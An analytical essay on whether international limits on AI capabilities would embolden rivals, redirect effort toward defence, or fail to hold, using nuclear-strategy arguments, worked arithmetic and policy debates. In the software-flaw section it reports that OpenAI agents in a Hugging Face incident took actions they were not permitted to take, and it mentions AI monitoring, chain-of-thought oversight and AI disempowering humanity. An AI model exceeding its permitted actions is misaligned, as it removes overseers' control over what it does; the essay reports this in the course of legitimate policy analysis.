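American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe once neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war. Some wanted to "couple" a European war to a global nuclear one, so that Moscow could not count on keeping it limited. This meant preserving the risk of a global nuclear war in order to prevent a smaller war.

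If limits on AI embolden rivals, they could engage in more of the espionage and covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues place at the bottom of their escalation ladder. A developer might also copy a rival's model by training its own on that model's answers. This method, known as distillation, requires no break-in, only enough access to ask the model questions. A state might also withhold chips, or the machines and materials needed to make them, until its rival gives way on another issue.

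All of these can happen without an agreed limit. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear weapons, notes that nuclear-armed states still face "powerful incentives to compete with one another". Rivals over AI would have such incentives too, so a burst of espionage after an agreement would not prove that the agreement caused it.

Even if the agreement caused a theft, the thief might have been displaced rather than emboldened. A company barred from training a large model could copy a rival's because it has no other way to get one. An emboldened thief could have stolen the model before the agreement, but steals it now because it expects a milder response. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the thief expected, which is rarely public.

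A state might use its new freedom to coerce a rival over chips. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a dilemma in nuclear crises, where whatever puts pressure on an opponent also makes the opponent more likely to escalate. It argues that a limited conventional threat can work against a nuclear-armed state if the threatened action would succeed while staying below the thresholds for escalation. If an AI agreement made both sides slower to escalate, more kinds of pressure would stay below those thresholds, and a government that would once have held back from a chip embargo might try one.

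Scholars including Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Coercion through Cyberspace*, have also applied Snyder's paradox to cyberspace. To see the logic, suppose that a government gains 2 from each successful probe, such as stealing a rival's model weights, and loses 100 if the probe sets off a serious conflict. Probing benefits the government on average only if the chance of escalation is below 2%.

Before the agreement, a probe would have a 5% chance of escalating. The government would lose 3 on average from a probe, so it does not try. The agreement calms both sides and lowers the chance to 1%. The government now gains 1 on average from each probe and carries out ten. The chance that at least one escalates rises from zero to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, even though each probe is safer.

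How much an agreement lowers the chance matters a great deal. The next table keeps the same gains and losses, and assumes that the government carries out ten probes whenever probing pays:

| Chance that one probe escalates | Average result of a probe | Chance of escalation over all probes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3 | 0%, because nobody probes |
| 3% | −1 | 0%, because nobody probes |
| 1.9% | +0.1 | 17.5% |
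| 1% | +1 | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | +1.9 | 1.0% |

A slight fall in the chance of escalation does no harm, because probing is still too risky to be worthwhile. The danger is greatest when the chance has fallen just far enough to make probing worthwhile, and it shrinks again if the chance keeps falling. Robert Powell (2003) reached a similar conclusion about American missile defence. He argued that it would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action against a new nuclear state, but that unless it was extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States.

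A limit can be worth having even if it emboldens rivals. For example, a limit might lower the chance of a disastrous race from 20% to 5% but lead rivals to make ten probes, each with a 1% chance of disaster. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 14%, which is still below 20%. The limit would do more harm than good only if it left the risk from the race above about 11.5%. The emboldening argument is therefore strongest against limits that reassure rivals without doing much to prevent a disastrous race.

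If both governments probe, they carry out twenty probes between them, and the chance of escalation rises to about 18%. If each theft also hurts the victim as much as it helps the thief, their gains and losses from stealing cancel out, and only the added danger remains. Each may continue anyway, because its own next theft still looks worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that the victim responds to theft the same way before and after the agreement. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In his model, a defender decides how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to try to take something from the defender, and the defender then fights or gives in. Neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose, but any fight might turn into one by accident.

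A higher risk of accident makes fighting worse for both sides. This helps the defender if the challenger was hesitating because of how bad a war would be. But if the defender was the one hesitating, the defender becomes more likely to give in, and the challenger can exploit that. The second case is more likely when neither side cares very much about what is in dispute.

The theft of one company's model may be such a case. A government that fears catastrophe might not respond, whereas one that trusts an agreement to prevent the worst might feel safe enough to punish the thief. If the thief gains 2 from the theft but loses 5 when punished, and punishment happens half the time, the average loss is 2.5. That exceeds the gain even before counting the risk of escalation. An agreement that made catastrophe less likely would then discourage theft. Whether an agreement emboldens a challenger may therefore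 depend on whether it also makes the defender more willing to respond.

### Whether small conflicts stay small

More theft and sabotage might be an acceptable trade-off for avoiding the worst outcome if these smaller conflicts never grew into it. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts two readings of Snyder's paradox that differ on whether smaller conflicts escalate in this way.

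The first is the "red-line" reading, in which the line is nuclear war, not a limit on AI models. Each side trusts that neither will cross the line, so each feels free to pursue smaller aims by force. On this reading, minor aggression carries a negligible risk of all-out nuclear war. Johnson says this remains the dominant view among scholars and policymakers.

He prefers the "brinkmanship" reading, a label he takes from Christopher Watterson. On this reading, small conflicts always carry some risk of running out of control, and states may use this risk to get their way. A government cannot credibly threaten to destroy itself over a minor dispute, but it can start a confrontation that might get out of hand and wait for its opponent to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

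Johnson gives several reasons why such confrontations are hard to control. In a crisis, leaders tend to see their own moves as harmless and the same moves by the other side as hostile, so each side can believe it is showing more restraint while they push each other to escalate. An aggressor may also wrongly believe that it can manage the risks, which Alexander George and Richard Smoke found to be an important cause of failed deterrence.

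The same could happen under an AI agreement that neither side wants to fail. One government might steal model weights to check that its rival is keeping its word. The rival might assume the thief wants a shortcut to the forbidden capability and quietly resume its own forbidden work as insurance. The first government could then discover that work and take it as proof that its suspicions were right.

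Snyder also accepted that limited conflicts could escalate. He wrote that losing a limited conventional war, or suffering a limited nuclear strike, could drastically increase the harm and risk a state faced by *not* striking first. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a provocation that made it seem dangerous to keep complying. For example, a state whose most advanced model had just been stolen might decide that holding back was now too dangerous.

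Johnson illustrates the brinkmanship reading with two invented stories about a war over Taiwan, in which fast AI-enabled weapons reduce human control and the fighting ends in a nuclear detonation that neither side intended. Johnson does not offer the stories as predictions, and they can show how a disaster might happen but not how often it would. They also concern AI as a weapon rather than limits on building it. Still, they give a reason to ask whether the 1% in the arithmetic is too low, and whether a government relying on such a figure could know it was right.

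The American political scientist Robert Jervis accepted Snyder's logic but doubted that nuclear stalemate would reliably keep conflict limited. He compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before.

This prediction differs from the earlier example, in which a government probed whenever it expected to gain more than it lost. In Jervis's version, a government wants its rival to feel a certain amount of danger. If it used to take a 5% risk to win a concession, and an agreement cuts the risk of each step to 1%, it takes about five steps to bring the total back to roughly 5%, so the agreement leads to more provocations without making anybody safer.

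Jervis's argument probably fits coercion over chips better than espionage. A state that threatens an embargo wants its rival to be afraid. A spy usually wants to go unnoticed, so a lower risk of escalation gives the spy no reason to add danger on purpose. A similar effect might appear in races between developers. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that, in a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

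Time also matters. Schram argues that most paths from a conventional to a nuclear war, such as false alarms and commanders who exceed their orders, become more likely the longer the fighting lasts. In his model, a conflict ends by accident in a nuclear exchange at a rate n, and by ordinary victory at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace. The probability that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

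n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

With illustrative values of 0.02 for n and 0.1 for α, this is 4.8% for evenly matched sides and 1.8% when the defender has a 90% chance of winning. Evenly matched opponents are in more danger because neither can finish the conflict quickly. A contest of theft and sabotage between two advanced AI states might have no clear end, so even a small danger at any moment could add up.

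Schram also finds that states may respond to this danger by acting more aggressively, to end a conflict sooner. He suggests this explains why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly. Similarly, a government that feared a long exchange of small cyberattacks might prefer a single attack that disabled a rival's largest data centre.

The size of provocations may therefore change as well as their number. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) presents a formal model in which states that use more military power also run a greater risk of nuclear war. When this trade-off is sharper, which Powell treats as a less stable nuclear balance, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. By the same logic, a more stable balance could bring fewer small clashes and more large ones, so a count of only minor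 incidents could miss that states had been emboldened.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, by Bell and Macdonald (2019), helps to narrow down when the paradox should apply at all. They distinguish four kinds of nuclear crisis according to whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation:

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
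|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from going first | Stability–instability | Brinkmanship |
| Much to gain from going first | Staircase | Firestorm |

Under an AI agreement, going first would mean breaking the limit before the others do. If the forbidden capability were a modest improvement in hacking, a state that cheated might gain little before its rivals caught up, and the top row would fit better. If it were superintelligence that gave one state lasting dominance, cheating might gain that state a great deal, and the bottom row would fit better. Snyder's paradox would then be a poor guide to the most dangerous capability. Minor provocations would be less of a concern than the risk that a state would break the limit to build superintelligence first.

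Nuclear stability also rests on guaranteed retaliation, which an AI agreement lacks. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American think tank RAND, calls it the true source of nuclear peace in the Cold War. Each side kept enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither had to trust the other's good intentions. An AI limit depends on governments keeping their promises, and one that breaks its promise undetected may win.

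An agreement that nobody trusts is unlikely to embolden anyone, so a critic who says rivals will certainly cheat cannot also assume they will feel secure enough to provoke each other. Both problems can arise if the rivals judge the agreement differently. One might trust it and begin to probe, while the other, which never trusted it, takes the probing as the start of something worse.

Both sides lose a nuclear war, but *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that only the winner of a race to advanced AI gets the prize, while the whole world shares the risk of extinction. It concludes that states will keep racing even if the chance of catastrophe is high, because they see certain defeat as worse. If so, fear will not hold anyone back at the top the way Snyder's argument requires. But the article assumes that the winner can control its AI and use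 it to dominate the others, which Katzke and Futerman doubt.

Displacement is also more serious for AI than the nuclear comparison suggests, because AI developers who compete below an agreed limit can acquire most of what they need to cross it. Better training methods, more efficient software and larger data centres all shorten the breakout time, which is the time a party needs to go from compliance to the forbidden capability. A border conflict between two nuclear states doesn't bring either closer to having nuclear weapons, since both already have them.

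To add this to the contest over two prizes, suppose that a unit of work on the lesser prize brings a rival half as far towards the forbidden capability as a unit of work on the top prize. Without a cap, each rival makes 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 units of progress. The cap cuts this by about half, to about 0.89, with shared, rising costs, and by less than a third, to 1.25, with a fixed budget. If the permitted work were as useful as the forbidden work and the budget were fixed, the cap would not slow the rivals at all.

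Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. He finds this reassuring because no single step would let one state dominate the rest. He rejects the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and suggests instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. But gradual progress makes a capability limit harder to keep, because a developer could approach it through work that everybody considered legitimate and cross it without deciding to.

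Comparisons with nuclear weapons are still common. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain for governing AI. Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and is developed in large part by private companies. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ, for instance by providing precise terms for strategic problems or by showing that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

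Snyder's paradox explains why states might provoke each other more under an agreement that they trust, but it doesn't predict how much more, and it explains little about companies. Two AI companies may copy each other's models or hire away each other's researchers, but neither was holding back for fear of starting a war. Displacement is the more likely problem for them, and the contest suggests looking first at which of their chips and staff could move to other uses.

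## The case that redirected effort can be a gain

Some people accept that limits move work elsewhere and see this as a reason to have them. Suppose two companies stop racing to build systems nobody can control and compete instead over medicines, cheaper models or protection against hackers. They would still be rivals, but the loser would lose only money, and everyone else would benefit. In the contest over two prizes, anywhere from none to all of the effort that a cap removed from the main prize moved to the lesser one. Anyone who thinks the lesser prize is good for the world will want more of that effort to move there.

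### Developing protective technologies first

The idea is older than today's AI models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural world after a single breach.

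Bostrom thought people had more control over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. The order matters because it is extremely hard to keep a dangerous technology from spreading further once many parties have it.

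The principle is less clear when people disagree about what counts as protective. Bostrom regarded work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains an advantage over its enemies. Rival states will each consider themselves the responsible one. He also wanted superintelligence early, because it would help reduce other risks. The same principle can therefore support a race towards the systems that red lines are meant to hold back.

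For years the idea circulated mainly in a small community. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote *Differential technology development* to make it accessible to a wider range of researchers and policymakers. Their *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024) compares the idea to promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change. It suggests delaying or halting technologies that increase risk while advancing defensive, safety or substitute technologies. For AI, a defensive technology might be a tool that repairs software, and a safety technology might be a better way to monitor a model. A substitute might be a narrow medical model that a hospital could use for a job that would otherwise need a general-purpose one.

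Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026) applies the principle to AI capabilities themselves. It observes that proposals for an international AI project focus on managing risk and leave out accelerating helpful capabilities. The note, which Forethought presents as work in progress, suggests what such a project should try to do, but it is not evidence that the project would succeed.

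### Using AI for defence

Rendall and colleagues think channelling the development of AI may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, because they expect superintelligence eventually to need only widely available hardware. One way to channel development is to build forms of AI that favour defenders, but they say that whether and how anyone can do this "requires more research".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of how such work might go. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build still more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems that are still safe to improve their means of controlling AI, which lets them safely use more capable systems.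 Carlsmith wants the second loop to stay ahead of the first or slow it down.

AI could do much of this protective work outside AI companies. It could repair software, watch for AI systems acting without permission, detect attempts to manipulate people, and speed up the development of vaccines and diagnostic tests. It could also help develop monitoring devices on computer chips and inspections that reveal less private information. Both would make a limit easier to verify, so some of the effort that a limit redirects could strengthen the limit.

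Carlsmith relates his proposal to "d/acc", an approach that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described in 2023. Buterin also favours defensive technologies, but his aims are broader and include protection against pandemics and authoritarian rule.

Pachocki argues that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He expects that an agent trained and instructed to do harm may go further than its operator intended, so defenders would have to deal with more than the plans of human criminals. He says defence will be a primary focus of how OpenAI deploys its models.

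An AI company has a commercial interest in concluding that the world needs more powerful AI. But Pachocki also calls for shared safety bars, and leaving defenders with weaker AI than attackers would be dangerous whatever his motives.

### What has to be true

A limit that redirects work is a gain only if it meets three conditions:

- The area it leaves free is less dangerous than the one it restricts.
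- Work in the free area does not bring the forbidden capability much closer.
- Rivals can tell defensive work from offensive work.

If the unrestricted area is just as dangerous, the limit only moves the danger there. If work in that area leads to the forbidden capability, developers still reach it, but less directly. And if a state cannot tell whether its rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack, it may prepare for the worst, and the rival may then do the same.

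Whether an area meets these conditions depends on the limit. If an agreement forbids models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, work on a narrow model that predicts which molecules might treat a disease probably meets all three. Research on cheaper models may meet them too, if it only makes existing abilities cheaper. But under a cap on computing power, the same research fails the second condition because it weakens the cap.

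### The example of software flaws

Automated discovery of software flaws is a harder case. The agreement on cyberattacks leaves companies free to build models that search programs for flaws an attacker could exploit. Software makers want such models so they can fix the flaws first. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining it.

A small calculation shows when such a tool makes people safer. Suppose that a program has ten serious flaws, and that anyone who searches it finds each flaw with probability t. An attacker needs only one. If the attacker searches before anyone has repaired anything, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

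1 − (1 − t)¹⁰

If the maker searches first and repairs whatever it finds, each flaw survives with probability 1 − t, and the attacker's chance falls to

1 − (1 − t(1 − t))¹⁰

This assumes that the two searches are independent.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance if the attacker searches first | Attacker's chance if the maker searches and repairs first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 38.5% |
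| 50% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 61.1% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Who searches first hardly matters with a weak tool, but with an excellent one it almost entirely determines whether the attacker succeeds, as Bostrom's principle would suggest. The table also casts doubt on his view that work which helps attack and defence equally is neutral. Even when the maker always searches first, improving the tool from 5% to 50% makes the attacker much more likely to succeed. The program becomes safer than it was at the start only if the tool improves further.

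Real software could be safer or less safe than this. If both sides use the same tool, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so the maker's head start will be worth more. But owners of old equipment may install repairs late or never. Carlsmith sees a possible solution in formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program behaves as its specification requires. If AI could do this for enough of the world's code, defenders would no longer have to find every mistake before an attacker found one. The proofs would still not protect against dangers that the specification overlooks.

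Searching for flaws is therefore probably less dangerous than building a model that attacks on its own, so long as makers get the tool early and make the repairs. The agreement doesn't ensure either. A system built to find flaws can also go beyond its task. Pachocki writes that in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents refrained from tricking people but took other actions they weren't permitted to take.

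Better defences could make states less secure in one respect. Carlsmith points out that some milder forms of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rely on states being able to sabotage each other's projects with cyberattacks. If better software made this impossible, a state wanting to stop a rival's project might have only physical attacks left.

The example does much worse on whether permitted work brings the forbidden capability closer. To find a flaw, a model must work out how a program behaves, guess where it might fail and test the guess. A model that attacks on its own needs the same skills, plus the ability to choose a target and keep going when a step fails. Reported flaws are also fairly easy to verify. Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so developers could quickly make models better at finding flaws.

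Suppose that, in the contest over two prizes, a unit of work on finding flaws brings a rival 80% as far towards the forbidden capability as a unit of work on the capability itself. With a fixed budget, the cap would then reduce each rival's progress only from 1.9 units to 1.7, about a tenth. The rivals might end up with much better software, but their breakout time would be nearly as short as without the agreement.

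Rivals also find it hard to tell what a search is for. Someone looking for flaws to repair uses the same kind of model and computers, and often the same code, as someone looking for flaws to exploit. Two rival states may also run much of the same software, so neither can assume that the other is examining only its own systems. The difference appears after a flaw is found, when someone who wants it repaired reports it and someone who wants to exploit it keeps it secret. Another government can count the reported flaws but not the secret ones, so a state could report a hundred and keep the five most useful.

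Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Rivals may find finished defenses easier to judge than research. Anyone with the skill can check a published repair or a proof that a program is secure, even if they distrust whoever produced it. Such evidence would show that a state had done some defensive work, but it wouldn't rule out offensive work.

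### When one model does many jobs

The difficulty with software flaws extends to much of the work a limit might still allow. Frontier developers train general-purpose models, so a company that improves its model's reasoning to help design medicines may also make it better at planning a cyberattack. The two uses would then differ only in what customers ask the model to do.

Protective research may depend on more capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the case for a race but gives two reasons why this might be so. Results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models could also do some of the research. Pachocki gives an example from OpenAI, where advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's chain of thought. If defence needs every advance in general capability, redirecting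 work to defence may do little to slow the race. Carlsmith worries that his approach could speed up dangerous development or give an excuse to people who want to push ahead with it.

The best reply is that developers can do much protective work without training a more capable model. A company could use thousands of copies of an existing model to repair software without making the model any more capable. The copies could run on chips that a limit had freed from training. Another example is using the best available models to secure critical systems, which Pachocki thinks there is only a short time to do.

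Carlsmith develops this reply with the idea of a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A pause at this stage may achieve more than an earlier one, because the AI systems can use the extra time to strengthen defences. Better precautions could also make the stage last longer.

Such a stage may never come, because AI systems might become able to overpower people before they are much help, or it might pass too quickly for developers to benefit. Systems this capable could probably also speed up AI research, so a pause would have to prevent developers from using them for that. Carlsmith accepts that people are right to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment. He adds that earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving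 governments and companies practice in coordinating.

Developers can also steer general-purpose models to some extent. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research in particular if it gave that more attention. This suggests that a company could favour some useful abilities over others. But OpenAI has chosen not to, because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. The ability to steer development helps little if competition leads companies to steer it towards models that build their own successors.

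Forethought suggests that some overlap is acceptable, and that it could be worth increasing the risk from dangerous capabilities "a little" to gain more from helpful ones. This is reasonable if the helpful work prevents more harm than it adds. But nobody has measured either amount for AI. A company that profits from the helpful work is also badly placed to judge how much extra risk everyone else should bear.

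The argument for redirecting effort is therefore much stronger when a limit stops developers from training more capable general-purpose models but lets them use the ones they have. If a limit forbids only autonomous cyberattacks, a company could come close to developing that capability while working only on software repair.

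## The case that capability limits will not hold

A limit can make a race safer, or steer work towards defence, only while developers keep to it, and many critics expect that they will not. Some of these critics conclude that the world needs a far broader halt, while others conclude that governments should set no binding limits at all.

### No clear moment of crossing

A model gains a dangerous ability over many versions, and unevenly. It may do one part of a task better than any person and fail at the next. Take a cyberattack with ten steps, from choosing a target to hiding the traces. If a model has to get every step right, and its chance of success at each is p, it completes the attack with probability p¹⁰ (assuming that the steps are independent):

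| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A developer might release one new version for each row. No version is much better than the one before at any single skill, but the first usually fails at the attack and the last usually succeeds. A ban on models that "can carry out" such an attack doesn't make clear which version would violate it. Even the first could be dangerous, because an attacker who used it against twenty targets would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

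However, the law often sets limits on continuous quantities. A speed limit is arbitrary too, but it works because the police can measure speed and drivers know the limit beforehand. Negotiators could likewise agree on a set of simulated networks for testing and a threshold score well below the level they fear. That margin may make the limit stricter than necessary. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, and banning the next generation then would probably have been a mistake. A limit that proves needlessly strict also makes people less willing to accept the next one.

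### Who decides what a threshold means

If a limit is vaguely worded, the developer is usually the first to interpret it, and it does so just when it has the most to lose from a strict reading.

In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automating AI research. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. It asked whether three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic then went back to the other five, some of whom had given answers that seemed inconsistent. It reported that all five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more doubtful,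 and gave the result as 0 out of 16.

The follow-up may have cleared up misunderstandings, and Anthropic published the details. But the company apparently did not question the other eleven again. Double-checking only the inconvenient answers tends to bias the result in the company's favor, even if everyone involved is honest.

Red lines can also shift. Some early proposals would have kept AI systems from acting online by themselves. Companies now sell agents that browse the web and run code, and the debate is now about what permissions these agents should have. Some critics think that each red line developers ignore weakens the next one. Others reply that laws against murder are still useful even though murders happen, but police and courts enforce those laws, and they don't enforce most AI red lines.

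One remedy is to merge the companies' own thresholds into a single minimum that outsiders can measure. Its supporters could then tell governments that every major developer already accepts it. The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, as they stood in 2025, show how much there would be to reconcile:

- OpenAI promised to halt further development, until it had specified adequate safeguards, if AI sped up its research enough. One measure was a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.
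- Anthropic, which has since revised its policy, set a threshold at two years' worth of average progress in one year. It measured progress in effective training compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, and took its average from 2018 to early 2024.

If AI tripled the pace of research, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed, leaving aside their different starting points. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, and they might settle on the weaker one because it restricts everybody least. OpenAI's threshold would also trigger late. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, a developer would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress when the halt began.

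A shared threshold would still be an improvement, because developers could no longer choose the interpretation that suited them and an auditor could compare one company with another. But developers could aim for a result just below the threshold.

### Stopping just short

A company can comply with a capability limit by stopping just below it, and it has good reasons to do so. It can sell the most capable model the rule allows, and it is ready to catch up if a rival cheats. If every developer does this, their breakout times (how long each would need to exceed the limit) all become shorter without anybody breaking the agreement.

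Suppose that one party needs three months to go from compliance to the forbidden capability. The others need two months to detect the breach and two more to carry out the response they have agreed on. The response then comes after four months, which is a month too late. To stop a breach in time, breakout has to take longer than detection and response together. The next table changes one quantity at a time:

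| | Breakout (months) | Detection (months) | Response (months) | When the response comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 month late |
| Faster detection | 3 | 1 | 2 | Just as the party crosses |
| Faster response | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | Half a month early |
| Stricter limit | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 month early |

A treaty can change response time most directly, since governments can decide in advance how to respond to each kind of breach. It can shorten detection time by providing for inspections, although Arnold's doubts about the visibility of AI progress apply here too. It can lengthen breakout time only indirectly, by setting the limit further below the dangerous capability or by capping how many chips each party holds.

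A treaty cannot stop researchers from finding better methods. If those methods halved breakout time every year, the one-month margin in the last row would disappear in less than four months.

A late response might still deter cheating if it were harsh enough. The threat of sanctions can restrain a company that would gain only a slightly better hacking tool, but it would do little against a state that expected the forbidden system to protect it from punishment.

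### Reaching the capability with permitted resources

Better algorithms also weaken a cap on computing power. As a rough example, suppose a forbidden ability takes 100 times as much computing power as the cap allows, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third of its previous level each year. Developers could then reach the ability without exceeding the cap after about 4.2 years. If it takes only ten times as much, they would need about 2.1 years.

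To keep the ability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. The cap would then affect more and more companies with no interest in the forbidden ability. Regulators could instead restrict research on algorithms, but such research is harder to police than data centres because a few people can do some of it with modest equipment.

A limit on the capability itself avoids this problem, but it depends on a good test and a developer willing to accept the result.

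### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that never signed can carry on as before. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that Amodei thinks a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. A non-signatory could also undo the limit for everyone by publishing its model's weights, since anyone with suitable computers could then run the model. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable models openly if nothing changes, according to their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

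The usual reply is that non-signatories still need chips, and that a few countries control the supply of them. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres and do more to stop distillation. Such measures could slow a developer without its consent. Some developers also keep up partly by copying the leaders, so they might slow down when the leaders do.

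However, export controls may make an agreement harder to reach, because China has less reason to sign a limit if it believes the United States will use the time to increase its lead. The controls are therefore more useful for delaying a rival than for winning its cooperation.

### The case for a much broader halt

Developers may be able to approach a forbidden capability through permitted work, as they could approach autonomous cyberattacks through software repair. One solution is to forbid much more of that work. A halt to all frontier training would close this route, and it would also lengthen breakout time because developers would stop further from the forbidden capability.

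Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand. They think governments should eventually use it. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under this plan, but high under both today's light regulation and an American government project to win the race. These ratings are their own judgements, which nobody can yet test.

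Some American politicians also want to go further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, called in October for a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum".

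Amodei fears that a halt would let authoritarian states get ahead, and objects that it would give up great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The broader a ban is, the more each party gives up by obeying it, and the more a secret project has to gain. A broad ban would still have the problem of vague wording. Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", which is at least as hard to test for as the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

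Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Their best answer to sceptics is that building an off switch commits nobody to using it. The monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism, so even a government that doubts AI will escape control has a reason to support it. That answer won't persuade people who fear the governments that would control the switch.

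### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks that leading AI companies are asking for rules that would protect them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. After Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November 2026, Sacks wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", as the South Korean outlet OhmyNews reported in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

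Sacks objected to regulating every model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations by which developers measure computing work), which he says Anthropic's lobbyists want Congress to do. Leading models take about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many. Sacks presumes that a start-up that adapted a freely available model above the 10²⁵ threshold would face the same obligations as Anthropic.

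Larger companies can absorb such costs more easily, as Sacks argued in remarks reported in EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $10 million. The same rule can therefore put small companies out of business while barely affecting large ones.

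This is a good reason to raise the threshold or give small developers lighter duties, but not a reason to have no limits. Sacks himself wrote in October that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But a higher threshold would need regular revision. If algorithms improved at the rate in the earlier example, in about four years a developer could match today's leading models with 10²⁵ operations, and a rule that applied only above 10²⁷ would not cover that developer.

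In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. This is good evidence that the concern is sincere and widely shared. It does not rule out self-interest behind any particular bill, because an executive who sincerely fears AI can still favour the version that hurts competitors most.

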